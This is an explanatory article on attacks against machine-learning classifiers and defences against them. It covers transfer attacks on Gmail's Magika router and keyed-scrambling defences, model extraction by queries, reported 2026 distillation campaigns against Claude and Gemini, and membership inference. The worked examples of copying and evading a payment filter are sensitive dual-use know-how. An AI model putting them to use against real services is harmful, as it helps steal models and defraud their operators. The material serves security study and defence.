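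The researchers first retrained the production model with a different random seed. Examples made by changing ten bytes to fool one surrogate also fooled the production model 35% of the time, compared with at least 90% for a direct attack. But an attacker can train more surrogates and look for a change that fools all of them, which is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one model. As the number of surrogates grew, the success rate approached that of a direct attack.

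Giving the production model a different architecture made it even harder to transfer attacks from a single surrogate. An attacker could regain much of the lost transferability by training surrogates with different numbers and sizes of layers, but success was not guaranteed.

The third defence hid which bytes the model reads by shifting the three segments by up to a few hundred positions. This also worked well against attacks that used a single surrogate. However, when the attacker trained up to 4,096 surrogates on different possible positions, the success rate rose above 90%. Sending test files to the target to narrow down the positions reduced the work the attack required.

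Training 4,096 models in full would take about 77 years on one graphics card, based on the almost seven days that Fratantonio and colleagues needed to train Magika. Surrogates may take much less time, since Magika was already very accurate after the first few of its 30 passes through the data.

Adversarial training came next. The researchers trained the private model on files altered to fool the public one. With up to ten altered bytes per file, its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%, and with 15 it fell below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had allowed for still succeeded nearly every time. If Gmail's files resembled the test set, a loss of two percentage points would mean two billion more misrouted files for every 100 billion processed. (Gmail's mix of files is different, so this is only a rough guide.)

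In *PubDef* (2023), Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues had more success with a similar method on photographs, training a classifier against attacks made on a few public models. On ImageNet, the classifier was 78.6% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 80.4% for an undefended model, and about 62% accurate under the strongest transfer attack they tried. But they assumed that the attacker could not train models. The Gmail researchers dropped this assumption, and the first three defences failed mainly because the attacker could train many surrogates.

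The fifth defence, similarity unpairing, changes the public model instead of the private one. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, developed it for companies that run a large classifier on their servers and release a small version for phones. The developer trains the public model to minimize

loss on the correct labels + λ × similarity of the two models' gradients

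where λ sets how strongly training penalizes similarity. One measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The bank's payment filter, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), and the fraudster's surrogate, with weights (1.8, −1.1, 0.6), have a cosine of 0.995, which is why attacks on one work so well on the other. A filter with three inputs has few accurate alternatives, but a network with thousands of inputs can often reach the same labels in different ways.

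In one of Hong and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, unpairing lowered the success rate of a query attack guided by the public model from 100% to 15%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Unpairing worked less well for models compressed to fit on a device. With one kind of compression, the attack still succeeded 74% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 97% on ImageNet.

For Magika, unpairing helped against an attacker who used only the public model, but an attacker who trained additional models with the same penalty needed to change far fewer bytes. Unpairing also does not affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Because the original release matched Gmail's parameters, Google would have had to replace those too.

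### Scrambling the input with a secret key

Google's deployed defence combines a private model with preprocessing that depends on a secret key. The preprocessing is based on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that scrambles data in 16-byte blocks through repeated rounds. Each round substitutes byte values, moves them around and mixes them together. The defended router divides Magika's 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks and applies one round to each. Developers train the model on files scrambled with the same key, so it learns to recognize file types from the scrambled bytes.

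The number of rounds matters because a classifier has to treat similar files alike, while a good cipher makes similar inputs look unrelated. In standard AES, an ordinary round spreads a change in one byte to four bytes of its block, and a second round spreads it to all 16. One round therefore leaves many regularities that the model can learn. If two PDFs differ by one character in a block, the encrypted versions of that block are completely different after several rounds, and the model can learn little from one about the other. Nasr and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply as they added rounds.

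Secretly reordering the inputs would not be enough. If a bank reordered the three inputs of its payment filter and retrained it, the filter would learn the same weights in a different order. A fraudster could still use an ordinary surrogate to find which way to change each input. The cipher's substitutions are nonlinear, so models trained with different keys probably respond differently to the unusual bytes an attacker introduces. An attacker could also train surrogates to cover the possible positions of the three segments, but there are far too many keys to cover that way.

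The researchers tested the defence against an attacker who had trained 512 surrogate models with other keys. Even when the attacker changed 50 bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling added less than a microsecond per file, while Fratantonio and colleagues measured Magika's normal processing time at about six milliseconds.

Earlier defences based on secret keys give reason for caution. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) scrambled blocks of an image, on the assumption that an attacker without the key would learn nothing useful about the model. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022), Rusu, Calian and colleagues broke a defence of this kind without the key. Their attacker knew the classifier's parameters and trained a substitute for the secret step until the classifier labelled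 images correctly again. The attacker could then follow the gradient through the substitute. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) accepts that adaptive attacks can bypass the previous keyed defence and proposes a stronger one.

Gmail keeps both the key and the parameters secret, and the test with 512 surrogates covered only the case where neither had leaked. If the parameters leaked, an attack like the one by Rusu and colleagues might work without the key. Replacing a leaked key would require retraining the model, which works only on files scrambled with the old key.

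### No longer the weakest link

Nasr and colleagues asked whether they could make Magika hard enough to fool that it was no longer the weakest part of Gmail's defences. They did not try to make it robust to every attack. An attacker will choose the easiest way in, so once another part is easier to beat, further work on Magika gains little. Hong and colleagues similarly aimed only "not to make the situation worse" by publishing a model.

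This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it requires knowing how strong the other parts are. In the invented example above, lowering the misrouting rate from 90% to 20% reduces the share of malware that gets through from 54.5% to 16%. If the correct scanner missed 50% of malicious files instead of 5%, the same improvement would reduce that share only from 59% to 52%, and the operator would gain more by improving the scanner. The study measures how hard the router is to fool but not how often the scanners fail, so it cannot establish which part is now the weakest.

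The number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort, as the researchers acknowledge. Many file formats have room for more than a thousand changed bytes, and with enough of them, even random values fooled the defended model. A 20% success rate may be enough for an attacker with many files to send.

The researchers also acknowledge that someone who obtained the parameters and the key could attack the model directly, and that someone with a large query budget could search for evasive files on Gmail itself. An attacker can open a Gmail account, send files to it and see which arrive. The scrambling does little to prevent this, so Gmail still has to watch for repeated, similar attachments. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that operators use secrecy, rate limits and monitoring against the attacks that these can stop, and train the model to resist transfer attacks from public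 models.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that an attacker gains no advantage from having the public version of Magika. Such an advantage can be large. Hong and colleagues found that a published model related to a server's classifier let attackers fool the server with 10 to 100 times fewer queries. A company could avoid this by building the public model from different data with a different design, but it would then have to maintain two training systems, and the public model might be less accurate. Keyed scrambling lets Google keep one basic design and train a private version of it.

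Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports that Magika has more than a million downloads a month and supports over 200 file types. The attack results come from an earlier model that supported 113 types, so fooling the current public version may take a different number of bytes.

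## Copying a model through its answers

Google made Gmail's classifier easier to attack by publishing a copy of it. Most operators don't publish theirs, but anyone who can send inputs to a classifier and read the answers may be able to build a copy, an attack called model extraction. The attacker uses the service as a customer would, without stealing the stored file or reading the parameters out of the hardware.

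Extraction can involve the same computation as distillation, a routine technique in which developers train one model on the answers of another. For example, a bank might use distillation to train a small fraud model on the answers of its large one. If a rival did this through the bank's paid service, against the terms of use, it would be extraction. Because the difference is permission, an operator can't tell the two apart from the resulting model alone.

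### What counts as a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three aims of model extraction. Here, O is the target model and Ô is the copy.

- Task accuracy: Ô(x) should equal the correct label as often as possible on real inputs.
- Fidelity: Ô(x) should equal O(x) as often as possible on some chosen set of inputs.
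- Functional equivalence: Ô(x) should equal O(x) on every possible input.

Accuracy and fidelity conflict wherever the target makes mistakes. Suppose the payment filter blocks a genuine refrigerator purchase. A rival who wants a good fraud filter would prefer a copy without that error, but a fraudster who wants to predict the bank's decisions needs the copy to repeat it.

Recovering the exact parameters is impossible for many networks. A common internal unit, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. Doubling all the weights leading into a ReLU and halving those leading out leaves the network's answers unchanged, so no number of queries can distinguish the two versions.

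Even a functionally equivalent copy can be infeasible to extract. Jagielski and colleagues describe small networks whose output is zero except on a tiny part of the input space, which an attacker can find only by luck. With 30 hidden units and 256 possible values per input, finding it can take about 256¹⁰ (roughly 10²⁴) queries. Anyone designing an efficient extraction attack therefore has to assume that the target was not built this way.

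### Four payments and their scores

The payment filter is much easier to copy. Suppose the bank returns the fraud probability p with each decision, and a fraudster sends one payment with all three inputs set to 0 and three more, each with a different input set to 1. The fraudster can then convert each probability back into the score z by taking the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Payment | Probability | Score from the probability | Probability to two decimals | Score from the rounded value |
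|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | 0.27 | −0.995 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.995 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | 0.12 | −1.992 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | 0.38 | −0.490 |

The score of the payment at the origin is the constant, −1. Subtracting it from the other three scores gives the weights 2, −1 and 0.5. The fraudster now has the whole model. Any four payments that give independent equations would also work.

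Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that copying a logistic regression model with d inputs always takes d + 1 queries. The models they trained on public datasets took 41 queries on average. They also tested the attack on models in their own accounts on Amazon's machine learning service. Copying one that recognized handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds and cost seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tried.

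By default, Amazon's service sorted the customer's numbers into bins before feeding them to the model, much as the bank turns payment details into x1, x2 and x3. The researchers found the bins' edges by searching for the values at which the output jumped, and then did the sorting themselves.

### Rounding and hiding the scores

The attack solves equations made from scores, so an operator might try to block it by withholding exact scores. If the operator rounds probabilities to two decimals, the fraudster still gets weights of 1.99, −1.00 and 0.51 (last column of the table).

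Rounding to one decimal causes larger errors, giving estimates of 1.69, −1.35 and 0.44. But the fraudster can recover the lost precision with more queries. As x1 rises from 0, the answer switches from 0.3 to 0.4 where the true probability is 0.35, and from 0.4 to 0.5 where it is 0.45. By repeatedly halving the search interval, the fraudster finds these switches at x1 = 0.190 and x1 = 0.400, which are 0.209 apart before rounding. The score rises by 0.418 between them, so the weight on x1 is 0.418/0.209, or 2.0.

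Tramèr and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models with several labels. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the copies were still much better than those made from labels alone.

Rounding works better for decision trees, which put an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an endpoint with a fixed label and score. The attacker uses the score to identify the endpoint, then varies one feature of the input at a time to find where the score changes, which reveals the questions. Copying a credit model with 26 endpoints on the commercial service BigML took 1,150 queries. Rounding can give different endpoints the same score, so the attacker can't tell them apart. For most of the classification trees in the study, rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined the attack.

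If the bank returns only "blocked" or "passed", the fraudster can still look for the boundary, where 2x1 − x2 + 0.5x3 = 1. Three searches along x1 are enough:

- With x2 = 0 and x3 = 0, the label changes at x1 = 0.5.
- With x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, it changes at x1 = 1.
- With x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, it changes at x1 = 0.25.

Raising x2 by 1 moves the boundary up by 0.5, so its weight is −0.5 times the weight of x1. Raising x3 by 1 moves it down by 0.25, so its weight is 0.25 times that of x1. The fraudster therefore knows that the filter is some positive multiple of

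x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.25x3 − 0.5

Each search starts with a range of 0 to 2 and halves it ten times, which locates the point to within about 0.002. The searches take 30 queries in total. The fraudster can't determine the multiple, which is 2, from the labels, and so can't reproduce the bank's probabilities. The copy still works for evasion because it gives the same smallest L∞ change for the example payment, 0.4/1.75 = 0.229.

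Hiding scores increases the number of queries needed to extract a model. For two-label linear models, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 label-only queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. A more efficient method trained a copy, queried the points about which the copy was least certain, and trained it again. After 827 queries, the copy agreed with the original over 99% of the time. Small neural networks took 108,200 queries on average for 99.2% agreement. Copying such a network would therefore save a customer money only if they needed more than 108,200 predictions.

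Hiding scores is worthwhile where customers don't need them, such as at a shop's checkout, but it protects a simple model very little. An attacker needs 30 queries to copy the payment filter when scores are hidden, instead of four.

### Training a copy on the answers

Attackers usually copy a large network by collecting inputs, having the target label them, and training a new model on the labelled inputs. They do not need to know the target's design, although *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites evidence that knowing it makes the copy more faithful.

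Jagielski and colleagues tried to copy an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images, by using its answers. The classifier's top five guesses included the correct label for 97.2% of ImageNet photographs. The attacker had 1.3 million unlabelled ImageNet photographs. The best copy, trained on the classifier's answers for all of them, scored 94.3% on the same measure. The same network trained on ImageNet's public labels scored 93.7%, so the billion private images had added little to the copy. The attack is more valuable when no public labels exist and the attacker would otherwise have to pay people to write them.

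Returning fewer scores did not help the operator much here. When the attacker queried only a tenth of the photographs and received five scores for each instead of a thousand, the copies were about as good as before.

An attacker can copy a model with fewer queries by also training on unlabeled images. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker had the 50,000 training images but not their labels. With 250 queries, the copy reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 53.4% for ordinary training on 250 answers. With 4,000 queries, it reached 93.3%. The target's accuracy was 95.75%.

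A trained copy rarely matches the target on every input. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with a classifier for small pictures of clothing, giving the attacker the target's training data, its starting parameters and the order of the training images. The copies still agreed with the target on only 93.7% of test images, because graphics chips do not always add numbers in the same order, and training magnifies the tiny differences that result. When the copies shared neither the starting parameters nor the image order, agreement was 93.4% on test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random noise.

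In the same paper, copies of a classifier for photographed house numbers agreed with it on up to 97.6% of test images, so 93.4% is not a general ceiling. Evasion does not require close agreement. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which most adversarial examples transferred from copies that matched the target about 80% of the time.

### Finding the weights from bends

An attacker who wants functional equivalence has to recover the weights. Suppose the bank replaced the term 2x1 in its filter with 2·max(0, x1 − 0.3), which contains a ReLU. As x1 rises from 0, the score stays flat until 0.3 and then climbs with a slope of 2. The bend shows where the unit switches on, and the change in slope shows how much it contributes.

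Jagielski and colleagues used such bends to extract networks with one hidden layer. Measuring the change in slope along every input gives a unit's weights relative to one another. It does not show which side of the bend the unit is active on, because other units usually make the score slope on both sides. A few more queries determine the side, and solving a set of linear equations then gives the last layer.

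The attack took about 150,000 queries for a digit classifier with 12,500 parameters and 1.2 million queries for one with 100,000 parameters. The larger copy gave a different label from its target on two of 10,000 test digits. The researchers also made copies with some extra training to correct errors, and every adversarial example they tried on these copies also fooled the target. But the attack works only if the attacker can get the raw scores as 64-bit numbers, and Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that returning only labels or altering the scores defeats it.

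Cryptographers took up the problem because a neural network resembles a block cipher, which also alternates secret linear steps with public nonlinear ones. By 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues had extended the use of bends to a network with eight hidden layers, still with full access to its raw scores. Chen and colleagues, using only labels, had copied networks with no more than four hidden units, because their method tried every combination of active and inactive units.

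Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, found a way around this. An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes, but the decision boundary itself bends wherever it meets the surface on which a hidden unit switches. The attack works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Repeated halving finds a point on the decision boundary.
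2. The attacker moves along the boundary until its direction changes, which means that some unit has switched.
3. The boundary is flat on either side of the bend, and the line or surface where the two flat pieces meet lies on the unit's switching surface. Several such bends from the same unit determine its weights, except for the sign.
4. To find the sign, the attacker walks away from the bend in both directions. On the side where the unit is active, later units change about 1.2 times as fast on average, so the next bend tends to come sooner. A majority vote over hundreds of bends or more decides.

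Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden units and 935,370 parameters, and recovered every sign correctly. But they computed the boundary's direction from the network's own parameters instead of from queries, and assumed at each layer that the earlier ones were already known exactly. They also left out the time needed to sort the bends by unit, which they estimated at weeks. The experiment shows that the parts of the method work on a network of that size, but the researchers did not copy the network using only the access an outsider would have.

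In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out the whole attack with queries alone. They replaced the walks in step 4 with a calculation on the bends already collected, which takes no new queries. Where a unit is active, its weights contribute to the direction of the decision boundary, so the angle between the weights and the boundary varies more from bend to bend than where the unit is inactive. About 50 bends per unit are usually enough.

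| Attack | What the attacker sees | Largest network | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Probabilities | One hidden layer, 2,225 parameters | 11,125 for 99.96% agreement |
| Jagielski and colleagues, without extra training | Raw scores | One hidden layer, 100,000 parameters | 1.2 million |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Raw scores | Eight hidden layers, about 1.25 million parameters | Not compared here |
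| Carlini and colleagues | Labels, with help from the parameters | Four hidden layers, 935,370 parameters | Not carried out by queries alone |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | Six hidden layers, about 14,000 parameters | 106 billion |

Ito and colleagues copied four networks that classify images of handwritten digits or clothing. The copies gave the same answers as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of inputs. The inputs were random noise rather than real pictures, but the recovered weights were also correct to about five decimal places.

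Copying each network with four hidden layers took about 5.3 billion queries. At Amazon's 2016 price, that many queries would cost more than $500,000, for a model with only about 13,500 parameters. Copying each of the deeper networks would cost more than $10 million. An attacker has little reason to pay this much for a digit classifier, since a few thousand labels are enough to train a good one.

The attack also requires the attacker to know the network's design and be able to submit any real number as an input. A service that accepts ordinary image files allows only 256 levels per color value, which is probably too coarse to follow a boundary precisely.

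Label-only attacks are also harder on deeper networks. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), the same three researchers found that a single unit that is almost always active can stop such an attack, because the attacker has to observe the unit switching between active and inactive. These switches become exponentially harder to observe in deeper layers. The networks in their later experiments had no unit that was always active.

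Other researchers are extending the attacks to different network designs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) includes label-only tests on a version of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. So far, exact label-only extraction has been shown only on small networks in laboratories, so an operator of a large image classifier has more reason to worry about trained copies.

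### Disturbing the answers and charging for them

An operator can also add errors to the scores instead of hiding them. Suppose the bank adds a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05 to every probability. The fraudster can send each of the four payments 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the error to about what rounding to two decimals would cause. The bank could make the error depend on the payment, so that repeating a query returns the same wrong number, but the fraudster could then average over many slightly different payments.

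A more careful defence chooses the errors it adds to the scores to mislead anyone who trains on them, while leaving the top label unchanged. An attacker can always discard the scores and train on the labels, so this defence can't protect the model better than returning labels alone. Stronger protection would require returning wrong labels, and honest customers would receive some of them.

Differential privacy guarantees a limit on what a model's output reveals about any one training record, but it does not by itself prevent someone from copying the model. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training procedure that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. This procedure protects the training records perfectly, but anyone can still extract the model.

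Proof-of-work makes the caller's computer solve a puzzle before each answer. If a puzzle takes one second of computing, the puzzles add four seconds of computing to the four-query attack, 30 hours to the 108,200-query attack, and 168 years to an attack with 5.3 billion queries. They therefore add the most computing to attacks that were already uneconomic. A shop with 100,000 genuine payments would also need 28 hours of computing. In 2022, Dziedzic and colleagues proposed making the puzzles harder for callers whose queries reveal more about the model. This spares ordinary customers only as far as the operator can tell their queries from an attacker's, which is also the difficulty with query monitoring.

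### Proving that a model is a copy

An operator that can't prevent copying may still want to prove it afterwards. One way is to plant a watermark in the model. In 2018, Adi and colleagues proposed using a deliberate backdoor as the watermark. The owner trains the model to give particular wrong labels to a secret set of images, and later checks whether a suspect model gives those images the same labels.

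A watermark can be good evidence of copying even if the suspect model gives the secret labels for only half of its images. Suppose the owner has 20 secret images with random wrong labels, and an unrelated model that chooses among ten labels matches each with probability 0.1. The chance that it would match ten or more is about seven in a million.

Such a watermark is better for identifying a stolen file than an extracted model. An attacker who trains a copy on answers to ordinary photographs never sends the secret images, so the copy may never learn their labels. A functionally equivalent copy would inherit the watermark, since it matches the target on every input, but attackers can't make such copies of large models. Owners can train the model so that the watermark and the ordinary task depend on the same internal features, which makes the watermark more likely to carry over to a copy. An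 attacker who suspects a watermark can train the copy further on clean data or remove some of its units, though this usually reduces its accuracy somewhat.

Alternatively, the operator can mark its answers so that it can recognize a copy later. If it deliberately mislabels one query in a thousand and records which ones, the training data for a copy made from 108,200 answers will include about 108 of these marks. Honest customers also get wrong answers at this rate. A photo-sorting service might accept that, but a bank would have to block some good payments or approve some bad ones to protect its model.

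Fingerprinting tests for copying without changing the model. The owner looks for inputs on which a copy would agree with the original but an independently trained model would not. The payment (0.79, 0.61, 0.19) is one such input. The bank's filter scores it 0.065 and blocks it, and the copy that the fraudster built from labels would block it too. A filter that another firm trained independently, such as 1.8x1 − 1.1x2 + 0.6x3 − 0.9, would score it −0.035 and let it pass. Agreement on one payment is weak evidence of copying, so the owner needs many such payments.

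The owner of a neural network can use adversarial examples to identify copies, but this test can miss copies and flag unrelated models. In the clothing experiment, copies trained on the target's own data agreed with it on only about two-thirds of adversarial examples. Unrelated models often make the same errors as the target, which is what makes transfer attacks possible. The owner therefore has to find examples that fool copies much more often than unrelated models, and show this on models whose origins are undisputed.

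Dataset inference, which Maini, Yaghini and Papernot proposed in 2021, tests a suspect model for traces of the owner's training data. A model's predictions tend to be more confident on examples it trained on than on new ones, and a copy may inherit some of this difference. Unusually confident predictions on the owner's private examples suggest that the suspect model derives from them. The owner doesn't plant a mark in the model, so the attacker has none to remove. But two honest firms may have trained on the same public images, or on data so similar that the test can't separate them. The owner may also have to disclose private records to whoever judges the dispute.

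All these tests have to guard against dishonest accusers as well as dishonest copiers. Someone with access to a rival's model can search for inputs that it labels oddly, then present them as an old watermark. Requiring a sealed, dated record of the secret inputs, deposited before the rival released its model, prevents this. But an accuser could still compute transferable adversarial examples on their own model and deposit those before the rival's release. At the 40.9% transfer rate that Goodfellow and colleagues measured, about eight of 20 would fool an innocent rival's model, though not always with the label the accuser recorded. Letting a neutral party choose the test inputs would make this much harder. Even a sound test shows only that one model derives from another, not that the person who derived it lacked permission.

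### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The largest reported cases of extraction involve language models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude and training their own models on the results. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on network addresses, account data and the timing of requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

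OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model.

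In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on the campaigns. It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and described distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on September 9 as lacking factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

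Anthropic's evidence is mostly account records that outsiders can't examine, and the company used the case to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. Reports from several firms and the agencies agree on the method and make it hard to doubt that large-scale copying took place, but they are weaker evidence of how much it contributed to each accused model.

The agencies advise companies to look for coordinated accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Like disturbed scores, altered answers give wrongly suspected customers worse service without their knowing why. The advisory also reports that the accused companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers Anthropic's October report that new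 defences had cut suspected extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 99%. The drop is encouraging, but it could also mean that some extractors have learned to avoid suspicion.

These campaigns are learning-based copying on a huge scale, so the method also applies to classifiers, but the query counts don't carry over. A language model's answer may contain hundreds of words of worked reasoning, while one label out of ten conveys at most 3.3 bits. But a classifier also has far less to copy. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, the 4,000 queries that produced a good CIFAR-10 copy would need six accounts, and the 30 label-only queries that reveal the payment filter would need only one.

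## What a classifier's answers reveal about its training data

Copying a model takes something from its operator. A classifier's answers can also give away information about the people whose records went into its training. Attackers look for this information in four main ways:

- In membership inference, the attacker has a complete record and wants to know whether the training data contained it.
- In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a training record and wants a sensitive value that is missing.
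- In property inference, the attacker wants a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records from one ethnic group.
- In model inversion, the attacker wants an input that is typical of a label, such as a face to go with a name.

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls membership inference the most general form of data leakage. NIST notes that attackers can use it as a step towards extracting whole records.

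### The smoker and the study

Suppose a study finds that smokers get a certain lung disease far more often than other people, and a classifier trained on the study's records predicts the disease from a person's habits. An insurer who knows that a man smokes can now apply this general finding to him and charge him more. This harms him, but it would have harmed him just as much if he had stayed out of the study, because the researchers would have found the same link without his record.

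Now suppose the study was meant to predict how the disease progresses, so it accepted only people who already had it. If the insurer can tell from the classifier's answers that the man's record was in the training data, the insurer learns that he is ill. This leaks information about him in particular, because it depends on his having taken part. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with cancer patients and a drug.

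Comparing results with and without a person's record also helps measure attribute inference, in which an attacker guesses a sensitive value about someone. If the attacker guesses correctly for 30% of participants and 30% of similar people who did not take part, the guesses rely only on facts about the population. If the figure for participants is 45%, the extra 15 percentage points measure the leak from their records. The comparison doesn't work for property inference, which targets a secret of the dataset's owner, such as the share of patients from an ethnic group, because one record barely changes that share.

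### A threshold for each record

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so a low loss on a record suggests that the record was one of them. The loss-threshold attack, which Yeom and colleagues published in 2018, labels a record as a training example whenever its loss is below a fixed value. The attack would reveal little about the payment filter's training data, because the filter has only four parameters. If the bank fitted the filter to a million payments, leaving one out would barely change the loss on that payment. The attack works better on large networks, which can memorize individual records.

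An attack that treats low loss as a sign that a record was in the training data is unreliable on records that are easy to classify. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested this attack on a CIFAR-10 image classifier, using equal numbers of images from the training data (members) and images from outside it (non-members). It was right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, only 48% were members.

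An attacker can find out how easy a record is by training shadow models, which imitate the target on similar data. The attacker knows which records each shadow model saw. Shokri and colleagues, who introduced the idea, trained a further classifier to tell members from non-members by the shadow models' outputs. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues uses shadow models to judge each record by its own standard:

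1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. The attacker gets each model's probability p for the record's correct label and converts it to ln(p/(1 − p)), as in the payment filter. These scores roughly follow a bell curve, while the probabilities do not.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models that saw the record and another to the scores from models that did not.
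4. The attacker queries the target and divides the height of the member curve at the observed score by the height of the non-member curve.

Suppose the scores average 3 when a model has seen the record and 1 when it has not, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target's score is 3.5, the logarithm of the ratio is

(3.5 − 1)²/2 − (3.5 − 3)²/2 = 3.125 − 0.125 = 3

so the score favors membership by e³, or about 20 to 1. For an easier record, the averages might be 3.2 and 3. The same score of 3.5 would then favor membership by only 1.08 to 1.

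If the attacker initially thought a record had an even chance of being in the training set, a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favor of membership raises that probability to about 95%. If only 1% of candidates are members, the same ratio raises the probability from 1% to about 17%.

### Why the false positive rate matters

In the example, a threshold of 2, halfway between the averages, classifies 84% of both members and non-members correctly, so it wrongly labels 16% of non-members as members. If 1% of candidates are members, only about 5% of those labeled as members actually are. Raising the threshold to 4.09 cuts the false positive rate to 0.1%. The attack then identifies only 14% of members, but 58% of the candidates it labels as members are correctly labeled.

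An attack's average accuracy doesn't show whether it can reliably identify anyone whose data was used for training. Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks. One always succeeds on a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random on the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first seriously threatens anyone. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many members of the training set an attack finds at a very low false positive rate.

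At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the loss-threshold attack found none of the CIFAR-10 members, while LiRA found 8.4%. On CIFAR-100, LiRA found 27.6%. LiRA used 256 shadow models. Training them for CIFAR-10 takes about 26 hours on one machine, at six minutes each. A version that needs less computation trains all its shadow models without the record and measures how rarely a non-member would score as high as the target does.

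### How well the attacks work now

Attacks are still improving. In *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compute a LiRA-style ratio for a record and compare it with the ratios of many other records. Each comparison measures how surprising the difference would be if the record were not a member, and the method combines these measures so that a few very strong ones count heavily. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, it found 4.45% of members on CIFAR-10 and 16.81% on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.27% and 11.60% for LiRA.

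How the operator trains the model makes a larger difference. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated LiRA on models trained with stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied alterations of the training images. They also tested transfer learning, in which a developer starts from a model trained on other data. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with the last column calculated from the one before it:

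| Training | Accuracy on new images | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Correct accusations if 1% of candidates are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA tests | 93.63% | 10.3% | 51% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.09% | 2.7% | 22% |
| The same, with transfer learning | 97.00% | 0.5% | 5% |

In this comparison, the better-protected models were also more accurate. However, the last row measures leakage only from the CIFAR-10 images, and the data used to train the starting model may also leak.

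The table also favors the attacker because it assumes the attacker can set the threshold using the target's own training data. Jebreel and Sánchez had the attacker set it using shadow models instead, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%. For the model in the middle row, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely. When 1% of candidates were members, about two-thirds of the attacker's membership claims were correct on average.

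*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) checked published attacks against four conditions: a target model that is not overfitted, competitive accuracy for that model, reliable identification of members when they are rare, and a practical amount of computation. No attack met all four. Results on language models are also modest. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran the LiRA attack on models with up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

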